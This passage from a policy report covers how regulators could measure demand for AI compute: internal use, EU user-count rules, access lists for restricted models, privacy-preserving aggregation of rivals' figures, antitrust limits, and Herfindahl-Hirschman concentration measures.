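Ansari left Microsoft's Azure out of the study because its OpenAI service is essentially OpenAI's product with Microsoft's business controls added. That makes sense for a survey of technical features, but a survey of demand would miss a major sales channel if it left out Azure. If it included Azure without separating out OpenAI's models, it could count their use twice.

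Reports can undercount the use of models that anyone can download. If a company runs such a model on its own machines, neither the developer nor a reseller has any record of the tokens. Reported demand might then fall because customers had moved to downloaded models.

### Developers' own use

Developers use their own models heavily without billing themselves for it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's statement that AI generates half of the new code at Google. During a shortage, internal use competes with customers' use, so the tokens served to customers can fall while total demand rises.

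Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how far AI is taking over AI research, and one of them would fill much of this gap. Each company would report how it divides its compute between training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (such as coding and research agents working for its staff) and serving outside users. Chan and colleagues want this measure mainly because a shift towards internal inference could mean that AI is doing more of the research. Comparing internal with external use would help to show whether that is happening or the company is just growing.

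They rate the measure's feasibility as "moderate to high", since developers probably already track compute closely to control costs and plan capacity. The main work would be sorting compute use into categories. They suggest software that labels each job sent to a computing cluster, and a second program that labels the logs of internal chats and agents. Outsiders could make rough estimates from spending, but without much detail.

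The categories could be hard to apply consistently. Consider a developer that uses 100 million accelerator-hours:

| Use | Million accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Training | 45 |
| Experiments and evaluation | 15 |
| Internal inference | 10 |
| Service to outside users | 30 |

In some kinds of training, a model writes large numbers of practice answers and learns from the ones that score well. Writing those answers is technically inference. If this took 12 million of the training hours, a developer that counted it as internal inference would report a share of 22% instead of 10%. Chan and colleagues warn that such differences could make companies' figures impossible to compare. A regulator would also have to decide how to classify AI features in a company's own products, such as the summaries in Google's search results, because outside users see them but nobody buys the tokens.

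The choice of unit also affects the reported split between training and inference. Chan and colleagues would measure compute in FLOP, but inference often uses less of a chip's peak speed than training does. If a developer divided its chip time equally between training at 40% utilisation and inference at 20%, training would account for two-thirds of its FLOP. Accelerator-hours would show the equal split, and they are the better measure of scarcity.

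Verification is the weakest part of the proposal, as Chan and colleagues partly acknowledge. Companies would collect the figures themselves and might understate their internal use if they feared government intervention. Because the figures are highly sensitive, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

### EU laws that count users

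The European Union already requires one kind of regular report on the use of AI models. Its Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and other risks online, makes search engines publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. The Commission can place a service with 45 million or more users under stricter rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT's web search feature began at 11.2 million in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and had reached 185.6 million by the latest update of OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

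| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | +269% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | +192% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | +32% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | +17% |

This is a rare public series on demand for a frontier developer's product, and it shows growth slowing sharply. But it measures how many people use the feature, not how much they use it, so someone who searches once a month counts the same as someone who searches all day. It also excludes people who use ChatGPT without searching and businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call the search users "only a slice". OpenAI says nobody should rely on the figure for any other purpose.

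A six-month average also hides sudden changes. If a service had 120 million users for five months and 240 million in the sixth, its average would be 140 million, only 17% above the earlier level. Publication adds further delay. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that OpenAI released its average for the six months to March 2026 on 27 April. That was more than six months after the period began.

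The Commission also took a long time to act on the numbers. Williams and Meijer reported in *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* that in April 2026 it was still assessing whether the law's stricter rules could cover ChatGPT. The published figure was already 120.4 million, but the Commission had difficulty deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was. On 31 August it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The consequences include yearly outside audits and sharing data with the Commission and national authorities, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

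OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. The European Commission may then be able to learn much more about use of the service, but the Act lets it demand data to check compliance, so it would have to tie a request for token counts to that purpose.

The EU's AI Act uses the number of business users as one guide to whether a model below its training-compute threshold still poses systemic risk. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The presumption doesn't settle the classification by itself, and developers have no duty to notify the Commission when they reach 10,000.

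The criterion is a crude measure of demand. A firm that registers and never sends a request counts as much as one that uses a trillion tokens a year, and the presumption is the same at 100,000 business users as at 10,000. The Act also has no rule for counting a business that registers with both the developer and a reseller. A regulator could build on the criterion by asking every quarter for the number of registered business users and how many of them had used the model.

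### What access lists would show

Developers have to decide who may use a restricted model, so they should have unusually good records of who wants it. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the access programme, Project Glasswing, began in April with nearly 50 partners. Anthropic then invited about 150 more from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations.

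A list of the organisations given access to Claude Mythos would show a regulator which industries and countries had access, and when they got it. The growth from 50 to 200 organisations would reveal much less about demand, because Anthropic chose how many to invite. Arora (2026), in *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries*, describes roughly 200 participating organisations, but Engadget says the new ones still had to pass Anthropic's security requirements, so the count may include some that failed or never started.

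Applications, if the developer accepts them, would be more informative than a list of organisations with access. Suppose 400 organisations apply for a restricted model in one quarter. The developer approves 150, refuses 150 on security grounds or because their work doesn't fit the programme, and puts 100 on a waiting list because it lacks capacity. The access list contains 150 names, but up to 400 organisations wanted the model. More chips would help only the 100 on the waiting list, so a regulator studying shortages needs the reason for each decision as well as the outcome. Where access is by invitation, there is no record of the organisations that would have applied.

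Access lists also don't show how much each organisation uses the model. A water company that checks its code once a year and a bank that runs the model day and night each count as one entry. A regulator would have to match the list to token records, which another company may hold. In November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that approved US public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work. If Amazon kept the records of approvals and use, Anthropic's own list might show only one reseller even if dozens of agencies used the model.

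The same organisation may be on several developers' lists. Arora reported that OpenAI was testing its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with partners by June, and a bank that wanted the best available tool would have had reason to seek access to both that model and Anthropic's Mythos. A regulator would need applicants' names to tell that two applications came from the same bank. Those names are sensitive, however. Press reports named NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the organisations getting Mythos, but Anthropic had not confirmed the full list.

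## How can rivals' figures be combined without revealing any one of them?

A regulator studying the whole market may need only total demand, or a measure of how concentrated that demand is, rather than each company's figures. Rival cloud companies or AI developers could provide those results without showing one another their order books, and sometimes without showing them to the regulator either. There are four main ways to do this.

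| Method | Who sees each company's figure? | Who can check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted statistical office | The office | The office, if it has legal powers to inspect | Companies must trust it to keep their figures secret |
| Independent auditor | The auditor | The auditor, using billing records | A court could order it to hand over the figures |
| Secure multi-party computation | Nobody but the company | Nobody, without a separate audit | False figures are hard to notice |
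| Published totals with added noise | Whoever adds the noise | Whoever adds the noise | Noise that hides a large company can swamp the total |

Flood, Katz and colleagues (2013), in *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information*, separate the problem of who sees the figures that go into a calculation from the problem of what people can work out from the result. Secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods for computing a joint result from secret inputs, solves only the first. Added noise protects only the result, so a regulator might want to use both.

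Giving the figures to one trusted body is the simplest option, and it may be good enough. A contractor's notes in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, a report from America's DataHub, describe the cryptographic alternative as slower and sometimes overkill. Companies have also voluntarily pooled confidential data through a third party. In 2001, dealers in credit default swaps (a kind of insurance against a borrower's default) began sending confidential prices to a company later known as Markit, which released the pooled data to all its customers at the same time. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) cites this arrangement as evidence that rivals will share data if everyone has equal access to the results.

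But whoever holds the pooled data takes on a legal risk. *Privacy-Preserving Network Analytics* (Hastings, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2020) notes that a court could subpoena the data. It also describes a study of Boston pay gaps that ran into trouble because nobody, including the large local university originally chosen to do it, would accept liability for a leak of employers' pay data.

### Adding up secret figures

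Abbe and colleagues wanted to let banks share figures without a trusted third party. They point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, even AIG and Lehman Brothers didn't have to report their leverage or market share to any regulator. Their "secure-sum" protocol lets companies add up their figures without revealing any individual company's figure.

Suppose three compute providers, A, B and C, have quarterly demand of 50, 30 and 20 million accelerator-hours. They agree that no provider's figure can reach 100, so the total must be below 300. They do all their arithmetic "modulo 300", which means they add or subtract 300 until the answer is between 0 and 299.

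First, each provider privately sends a random number between 0 and 299 to each of the others:

| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 120 | 210 |
| From B | 75 | – | 260 |
| From C | 190 | 45 | – |

Each provider then takes its own demand, adds the numbers it received and subtracts the numbers it sent:

- A: 50 + 75 + 190 − 120 − 210 = −15, which becomes 285
- B: 30 + 120 + 45 − 75 − 260 = −140, which becomes 160
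- C: 20 + 210 + 260 − 190 − 45 = 255

Finally, all three announce their answers and add them up. The sum is 285 + 160 + 255 = 700, and subtracting 300 twice gives 100, the true total. Each random number cancels out because one provider added it and another subtracted it.

A can't work out B's demand from the 160 that B announced. A can remove the two numbers it exchanged with B, which leaves 115. This is B's demand plus the number B received from C, minus the number B sent to C. A doesn't know either of those numbers, so B could have had any demand and still ended up with 115.

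Abbe and colleagues prove that each participant learns only the total and what it can deduce from the total and its own figure. The proof assumes that everyone follows the steps and nobody colludes. The protocol also works only if everyone finishes. If C went offline after exchanging random numbers, A and B would add 285 and 160 and get 145 instead of their actual combined demand of 80.

The providers can use a second round to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage market shares. (The next section explains how to interpret it.) Each provider now knows the total, so it can work out its own share and square it. They run the protocol again on the squares, using a modulus of 30,000 because each square could be as high as 10,000. The result is:

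HHI = 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

They need new random numbers for the second round. If they used the same random numbers and the same modulus in both rounds, anyone could subtract A's first announced answer from its second. The random numbers would cancel, leaving 2,500 − 50 = 2,450. The only positive number whose square exceeds it by 2,450 is 50, so this would reveal A's demand.

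Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the secure sum on 24 years of real-estate lending by Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. The figures the banks would have announced looked like noise, but they added up to the right total in every quarter. The lending data were already public, so the demonstration showed that the method worked but not that banks would trust it.

### What the result can give away

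The protocol can work perfectly and still expose every provider. A knows that its own demand is 50 and that the total is 100, so its rivals must have 50 between them. It also knows that its own share contributes 2,500 to the HHI, which leaves 1,300 for the others. If their demand is *b* and *c*:

b + c = 50

b² + c² = 1,300

Squaring b + c = 50 gives b² + c² + 2bc = 2,500. Since b² + c² = 1,300, bc = (2,500 − 1,300) ÷ 2 = 600. The only two numbers that add up to 50 and multiply to 600 are 30 and 20.

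A can't tell from the equations which rival has 30 and which has 20, but would probably know which rival was bigger. B and C can do the same calculation from their own figures. Cryptography can't prevent this, because A uses only its own figure and the results that everyone agreed to share. Hastings and colleagues give a simpler example, in which two people securely compute their average salary and each can then work out the other's.

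Adding contributors gives only limited extra protection. Suppose C were really two providers with demand of 12 and 8. The total would still be 100, and the HHI would be 3,608. A could no longer work out its three rivals' exact figures, but it could calculate that the largest was between about 23 and 30. If two of the four providers shared their figures with each other, they could again work out the other two exactly.

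Withholding one of the statistics protects the three original providers better. If they release only the total, A learns that B and C have 50 between them, but not how it is split. Releasing only the HHI is harder because each provider needs the total to calculate its share. They would need a more complicated protocol that does the division without showing anyone the total.

They could also send the results only to the regulator. Each provider would run the protocol once on its demand and once on its demand squared, sending its masked answers to the regulator instead of announcing them. The regulator would get a total of 100 and a sum of squares of 3,800, and would calculate:

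HHI = 10,000 × 3,800 ÷ 100² = 3,800

The providers would learn nothing about one another. The regulator could work out that the largest provider had between 42% and 51% of demand, but not the exact figure. If it already knew one provider's demand, perhaps from published accounts, it could recover the other two as A did.

Publishing combined figures repeatedly can also reveal individual ones. Flood and colleagues give the example of a university that publishes each department's average salary every month. When a professor joins, anyone who knows the number of staff can calculate the newcomer's pay from two months' averages. Similarly, if a fourth provider joined the scheme and the total rose from 100 to 112 while the others' demand was steady, everyone would know that the newcomer's demand was about 12.

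### Rules for publishing totals

Statistical offices have long faced this problem in industries with only a few large companies. They use disclosure control, a set of rules for withholding or blurring figures that would reveal too much about one company.

The simplest rule is to require a minimum number of contributors, often three. If only two contributed, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. With a third, each can learn only the sum of the other two figures, unless two contributors share their figures to work out the third's.

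A minimum count doesn't help much if one company accounts for nearly everything, so offices also use dominance rules. An office might withhold a total if the two largest contributors provide more than 75% of it. A and B provide 80%, so this rule would block publication. Another version, the "p% rule", tests how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure. B can subtract its own 30 from the total and conclude that A has at most 70, which is 40% more than A's actual 50. If the office required a gap of at least 15%, it could publish the total. It could not safely publish the HHI as well, because B could then calculate A's demand exactly.

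A regulator that withholds one figure often has to withhold a second. Suppose it plans to publish demand for the world, North America and "everywhere else", and only two providers operate outside North America. Hiding the "everywhere else" figure doesn't protect those providers if readers can subtract North America from the world total.

Minimum counts can also remove a lot of useful data. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes an Estonian study of students' employment in which statisticians compared encrypted records with a conventional version that left out students whose educational background matched fewer than two others. This rule removed 10% to 30% of the sample, and the losses were biased because it removed the most unusual students. When the statisticians applied the rule to tax data too, they lost 84% to 97%. In an earlier experiment reported by Bogdanov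 (2015), a minimum group size of three excluded 54% of master's students and 78% of PhD students.

The frontier compute market has the same problem, because its most important customers are also its most unusual. In the cloud provider's report by customer size shown earlier, the top group has only one member. The provider could merge it with the next group to make a group of seven, but that customer would still account for 57% of the merged total. A strict dominance rule would require withholding the merged total too, which would hide most of the provider's business.

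Rounding keeps more of the data. If the three providers published the total but rounded the HHI to the nearest 500, they would announce 4,000. The true value could be anywhere from 3,750 to 4,250, so A could conclude only that its larger rival had between 25 and 41, instead of exactly 30. The regulator and the public would also lose precision, because the published HHI wouldn't change if the true one rose from 3,800 to 4,200.

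Delaying disclosure makes some information less sensitive. A chip reservation, for example, reveals much less about a developer's next model once that model has come out. But a regulator who wants to spot a sudden rise in demand can't wait that long. Abbe and colleagues argue that secure computation could make banks willing to release totals sooner. That seems plausible when companies mainly fear that someone will see their individual figures, but less so when a total released early is enough to reveal those figures.

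### Adding noise

A regulator could instead publish every total after adding a random amount to it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much randomness is enough. It requires that the published result be nearly as likely with any one contributor's data as without it. More precisely, let *M* be a random procedure for producing a statistic, and let *x* and *y* be two datasets that differ only in one contributor's data. *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

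Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(y) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Flood and colleagues give 0.1 and 0.01 as typical values. When ε is 0.1, including a company's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. This guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, which is a big advantage over minimum counts.

A common way to meet the standard is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is:

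largest effect one contributor can have on the total ÷ ε

This works well for small customers. In the report by customer size, 900 customers each used under 100,000 accelerator-hours, for a total of 9 million. With ε at 1, the average error would be 100,000 hours, or about 1% of the total. With ε at 0.1, it would be 1 million hours, or 11%, which is small enough that a large change would still show.

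Differential privacy works badly for large companies, which Flood and colleagues say "have no crowd big enough to hide in". Suppose five providers have demand of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 million hours, 100 million in all. To hide whether the largest took part, the regulator must add enough noise to mask a contribution of at least 30 million hours. With ε at 1, the average error would be 30 million hours, and the published total would be below 70 million or above 130 million more than a third of the time. With ε at 0.1, the average error would be 300 million hours, three times the true total.

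They suggest a weaker standard that hides changes in a company's figure only up to a fixed amount. If the regulator set that amount at 2 million hours and ε at 1, the average error would fall to 2 million, or 2% of the total. The published figure would hide whether the largest provider had 30 million or 31 million hours, but not that it was large. It also wouldn't hide a frontier training run, because a developer that reserved 10,000 chips for 90 days would use 21.6 million hours, more than ten times the protected amount. Flood and colleagues leave open whether this kind of limit would protect trade secrets.

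Noise also makes frequent reports less accurate. Each release leaks a little information, and the leaks add up, so two totals published with ε at 0.5 each give only as much protection as one with ε at 1. Suppose a regulator protects changes of 2 million hours and allows a total ε of 1 for the year. Four quarterly totals could use 0.25 each, with an average error of 8 million hours. Weekly totals would have an average error of 104 million hours, when the weekly total itself is only about 8 million. Noise could therefore protect an occasional public report, but not a weekly one meant to catch surges.

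A regulator that holds the exact figures can keep using them and add noise only to what it publishes. If nobody should hold them, the companies could generate the noise within the secure computation. They would have to do this jointly, because a company that knew the noise could subtract it.

### What competition law allows rivals to share

Companies that exchange figures also have to worry about antitrust law. Rivals that know how much the others are selling may find it easier to hold back supply or keep prices high without making an explicit deal.

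US competition authorities used to offer companies a fairly clear test for surveys of prices and costs. In health-care guidelines from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each published statistic also had to cover at least five companies, none of which could account for more than 25% of it. Companies in other industries came to rely on this "safe harbour" too.

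The three providers in the example would not have qualified for the exemption because there were too few of them and A's share was too large. Adding small providers wouldn't necessarily have fixed this. If no company has more than 25%, the HHI can't exceed 2,500, so any group with a higher HHI would have failed however many companies it included. The exemption was therefore least useful in concentrated markets. Data more than three months old would also have come too late to warn of a surge.

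The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. Justice Department officials considered them outdated, partly because companies can now use software to infer useful information about rivals from data that once seemed too old or too general. Although the withdrawal didn't make exchanges of data illegal, companies lost a simple way to tell in advance whether the authorities would object. They now have to consider how concentrated their market is and how rivals might use the data. Guidance on sharing information about compute customers, which Egan and Heim asked for, would therefore be more valuable now.

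Secure computation still leaves an antitrust problem. It keeps a company from seeing its rivals' order books, but a company that receives the total still learns their combined demand. It could see that they were short of customers and decide not to expand. Sending the results only to the regulator would avoid most of this problem.

### Secure computation in practice

Estonian technology companies have done something close to what rival cloud providers would need to do. Their trade association wanted fresher figures than those in the government's annual report, which were more than half a year old when published. But the association's board consisted of leaders of competing companies, so members were reluctant to send it their accounts. *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis*, by Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, describes the system the association began using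 in 2011. Each company's web browser split its figures into three random-looking pieces and sent them to servers run by three different members. No single server could reconstruct a figure. About half of the 12 companies that answered a survey said they had submitted their data because of the security.

The system had two weaknesses that AI companies would probably not accept. One administrator set up all three servers and ran the calculations, which undermined the idea that three independent parties were guarding the data. The system also gave the board a sorted list of the companies' values for each measure, without names. If there were only three cloud providers and the list read 50, 30, 20, everyone could guess which value belonged to which company.

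Boston's study of pay gaps has involved many more employers. According to Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues in *PETs in Practice* (2024), the city became interested in 2013, and Boston University proposed secure computation after the project stalled. Getting the system running took two years, partly because the researchers spent a lot of time explaining it to employers.

Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes one method. Each employer adds a huge random number to its pay total, then sends the disguised total to the university and the random number to an independent third party. The third party gives the university only the sum of the random numbers, which the university subtracts from the sum of the disguised totals to get the employers' combined pay. Employers don't need to exchange numbers with one another, and they can correct mistakes by resubmitting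 while the collection is open. But the university and the third party could uncover any employer's figures if they colluded.

The first report in 2016 covered 69 companies and 112,600 employees, according to Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. The latest results, in Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026), come from 125,000 employee records at 101 organisations. Women earned 12 cents less than men for each dollar in 2025, compared with 21 cents less in 2023. But participation is voluntary and is down from 134 companies in 2021, so changes in who takes part could account for some of the narrowing. Such changes would distort a voluntary compute scheme much more, because one large provider's departure could look like a collapse in demand.

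Massachusetts has since chosen the university's system for the pay reports that the law requires from employers with 100 or more workers. This is a useful precedent for regulators because it combines compulsory reporting with a method that keeps each employer's figures hidden.

Secure computation can also match records about the same person or company across databases. A regulator would need to do this to add up one customer's compute use across several providers. The Estonian students study matched 10.5 million tax records with 623,361 education records to examine whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. Preparing the data took about 385 hours of computing. The country's data protection authority decided that the researchers didn't need its permission because they weren't processing personal data in the legal sense.

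The study also showed how easily errors can go unnoticed when nobody can look at the data. The software treated missing income values in a way that made most students appear to have no income, and fixing this took about six days of computing. An analyst then used the old version of the program by mistake, which added another eight days. The researchers found a separate error in students' enrolment status very late because the graphs it produced looked plausible. They couldn't correct all the graphs before the servers shut down as agreed.

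In the United States, a pilot at the Department of Education matched records from a student-aid survey with the national database of student loans. Normally, the survey team must send students' social security numbers to the database's managers, who send back financial details. *Inter-Activity Sharing of Sensitive Data for Statistics via Secure Multi-party Computation* reports that the pilot accurately reproduced part of the department's 2015–16 statistics on average federal aid without exchanging this information, with reasonable computing time and network traffic. *A Federal Government Privacy-Preserving Technology Demonstration*, from Georgetown's MDI, calls the system a prototype. The pilot involved two parts of one department, so it provides little evidence about whether commercial rivals would cooperate.

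### What if a company enters a false figure?

A secure sum is accurate only if the figures that go into it are. Suppose A reports 30 million hours instead of 50 million. The total falls to 80 million, and the HHI falls from 3,800 to about 3,440, so the market looks smaller and less concentrated than it is. The regulator sees nothing wrong. Lying can also give A an advantage over honest companies, because A can correct for its own lie and work out its rivals' true figures from the results, while B and C get false ones.

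Abbe and colleagues reply that secrecy removes the main reason to lie, because a truthful figure stays private. This argument is reasonable if companies mainly worry about leaks. But a provider might still understate its demand to avoid attention from competition authorities, or overstate it to impress investors. Abbe and colleagues accept that the system would also need random inspections and severe penalties.

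Those inspections needn't expose every company. An auditor could ask A for the four random numbers it had exchanged with B and C, then ask B and C to confirm them. It would reverse A's calculation:

285 − 75 − 190 + 120 + 210 = 350, which becomes 50

The auditor could then compare this 50 with A's billing records, using the checks described earlier for cloud providers. If A had entered 30, the auditor would see the mismatch. A could hide the mismatch only by persuading B or C to confirm a false random number. The auditor wouldn't see the numbers that B and C had sent each other, so this check alone wouldn't reveal their figures, though the published total and HHI still might.

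Regulators could also compare sellers' records with buyers', as described earlier, without seeing either set. Estonia was losing more than €220 million a year to avoidance of value-added tax, so its parliament passed a law requiring companies to declare their sales and purchase invoices. The president vetoed it over confidentiality and the burden on companies. Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues then built a prototype, described in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection*, that analysed the invoices using secure computation. Compute providers and AI developers could use the same approach to compare hours sold with hours bought, revealing only the mismatches to the regulator.

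## Which measures would show that demand is concentrated?

Demand is concentrated when a few companies account for most of it. Once a regulator has each company's figures, it can measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) from the previous section, which adds up the squares of their percentage market shares. The index is easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide which companies belong in the same market and which are really independent of each other.

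### The index and the US threshold

A simpler measure is the combined share of the largest firms, usually the top three or four. It doesn't show how evenly those firms divide the market. In both of these invented markets, the four largest firms have 80% and hundreds of tiny firms have the rest:

| | Market X | Market Y |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the four largest | 40%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% |
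| Combined share | 80% | 80% |
| HHI | 2,200 | 1,600 |
| Equivalent number of equal firms | 4.5 | 6.3 |

The tiny firms add almost nothing to the HHI, because squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. The last row is 10,000 divided by the HHI, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

US competition authorities would call Market X highly concentrated, but not Market Y. The threshold is an HHI of 1,800, set in *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A market of five equal firms would exceed it, with an HHI of 2,000, but a market of six would not, with an HHI of 1,667. The authorities used the same threshold from 1982 until 2010, when they raised it, and returned to it in 2023. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* describes the 2023 guidelines as still shaping merger review.

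The HHI threshold of 1,800 was designed for judging mergers. The authorities presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, though the companies can rebut this. A high HHI does not mean that anyone has broken the law. The European Commission's draft guidelines no longer treat market shares and concentration thresholds as decisive on their own, according to Mondaq's *A Guide To The Proposed Changes To EU Merger Rules*. For compute, 1,800 is best used as a familiar reference point.

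### Sellers and buyers

Most published figures describe concentration among sellers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for sellers of those chips is therefore at least 86², or about 7,400. That figure doesn't show whether the chips go to three customers or three thousand. With demand data, a regulator could calculate a second HHI from each customer's share of purchases.

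The two indexes can differ greatly. For example, ten compute providers could each have 10% of sales, while one AI developer rents 60% of every provider's chips and a different, smaller customer at each provider rents the rest.

Sellers' HHI: 10 × 10² = 1,000

Buyers' HHI: 60² + 10 × 4² = 3,760

All ten providers would lose most of their business if the developer stopped renting, and the smaller customers might find no chips available if it expanded. A regulator that looked only at the sellers would miss this and see a market with plenty of competition. A single provider can also depend this heavily on one customer. Microsoft's 62% share of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue alone gave CoreWeave a customer HHI of more than 3,800.

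To find the buyers' HHI, the regulator must recognise the same customer at different providers. If the ten providers reported their customers under unrelated account numbers, the large developer would look like ten customers with 6% each. The buyers' HHI would then be:

10 × 6² + 10 × 4² = 520

The true figure is seven times higher. The lack of a common identifier therefore distorts measures of concentration but not of total demand.

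A shortage can make demand look more concentrated than it is. Suppose providers have 100 million accelerator-hours to sell. A developer with a long-term reservation asks for 60 million and gets them all. Four others ask for 20 million each and get 10 million each. The large developer's share is 60% of deliveries but only 43% of requests, so the HHI is 4,000 based on deliveries and about 2,650 based on requests. Rationing accounts for the difference, although some requests may be inflated.

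The result also depends on which buyers the regulator includes. Suppose, in line with Epoch AI's estimates described earlier, that OpenAI used 15% of the world's AI compute and four other leading developers used 35%, split evenly among them. These five would contribute only about 530 points to the HHI for all AI compute. But if the regulator counted only these five, OpenAI's share would be 30%, the others would have 17.5% each, and the HHI would be 2,125.

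The broader calculation suits a regulator studying who competes for chips, because a bank that rents H100s leaves fewer for other buyers, just as a frontier developer does. The narrower one suits a regulator that wants to know how many companies have enough compute to train the most capable models.

The regulator also has to measure demand separately at each level of the supply chain. If it put Microsoft's chip purchases and OpenAI's rentals from Microsoft in the same list of buyers, it would count some chips twice.

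### When to count two companies as one

Suppose four developers each account for 25% of demand. The HHI is:

4 × 25² = 2,500

If two of them are so closely tied that the regulator treats them as one buyer, it becomes:

50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750

Combining two firms that each have a 25% share raises the HHI by 1,250 and lowers the equivalent number of equal firms from 4 to 2.7, although nobody has bought more compute. The increase follows a general rule in the US guidelines that combining firms with percentage shares of *a* and *b* raises the HHI by 2*ab*, here 2 × 25 × 25.

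A full merger puts two companies under common control, so there is little doubt that they should count as one buyer. It is less clear how to count companies linked by investments or supply contracts. For measuring demand, the most useful test is probably who decides how much compute to order. If an investor can veto a developer's compute purchases, or decides how to divide scarce chips between the developer and the investor's own AI lab, it makes sense to treat the two as one buyer. A minority stake that only entitles the investor to a share of the profits is a much weaker reason to combine them, because the developer still makes its own decisions.

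Under an exclusive supply contract, a developer may choose how much to buy but must buy it all from one cloud company. The developer and the cloud company are still separate buyers, but other clouds can't compete for the developer's business. If the developer accounts for 40% of demand and its supplier wins a tenth of the rest, the supplier has 46% of all sales but only 10% of the business that was open to competition. A regulator would need both numbers to understand the supplier's position.

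Outsiders often can't apply these tests because the contracts are private. In January 2024 the FTC began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using its "6(b)" power to compel companies to provide information. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment. Each cloud company invested in an AI developer, supplied it, and competed with it by developing its own models.

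The FTC staff published their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a year later. According to the FTC's announcement, it found that the cloud companies' investments had given them rights to equity and a share of revenue, as well as certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, notes that the report included details of the partnerships that had not been public. A regulator would need this kind of information to decide whether to group two companies.

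The study did not settle how to group them, and the staff said they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally. Anthropic is especially hard to group because its two cloud partners compete with each other. If five buyers have 20% each, and one is a developer with investments from two of the others, counting all five separately gives an HHI of 2,000. Grouping the developer with one investor gives 2,800. Grouping it with both gives 4,400, but treats two rival cloud companies as a single buyer. Unless one investor clearly controls the developer's orders, it would be more sensible to count all three separately and report the ties alongside the index.

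The ties also change faster than a year-long study can track. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They found 35 documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in April 2026 alone. One described the partnership as no longer exclusive, although Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. A regulator that had grouped the two companies because of an exclusive contract would have had to reconsider that grouping.

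Public documents can also conflict on basic facts. Cen and colleagues found one February 2026 report that put NVIDIA's planned investment in OpenAI at roughly $20 billion and another from the same month that mentioned a letter of intent for up to $100 billion. Public reports can alert a regulator to a tie between two companies, but the regulator would still need the contract to know what rights came with the money.

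### Why published estimates disagree

Estimates of concentration in AI published in 2026 range from very low to well above the US threshold. Relevant papers include those by Akimitsu and by Cen and colleagues, as well as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which is about the price of model access.

| Source | What it counts | HHI | Equal firms | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu, models | Use of models on one routing platform, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 | Developers' direct sales |
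| Akimitsu, cloud | Revenue from cloud infrastructure, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 | Compute that companies use themselves |
| Du | Estimated shares of the market for running models, early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 | Actual sales volumes |
| Cen and colleagues | Publicly reported compute and hardware relationships, 2022 to 2026 | 540 | 18 | The size of each deal |

All four figures mostly reflect suppliers or a mixture of suppliers and customers, so none of them is a buyers' HHI.

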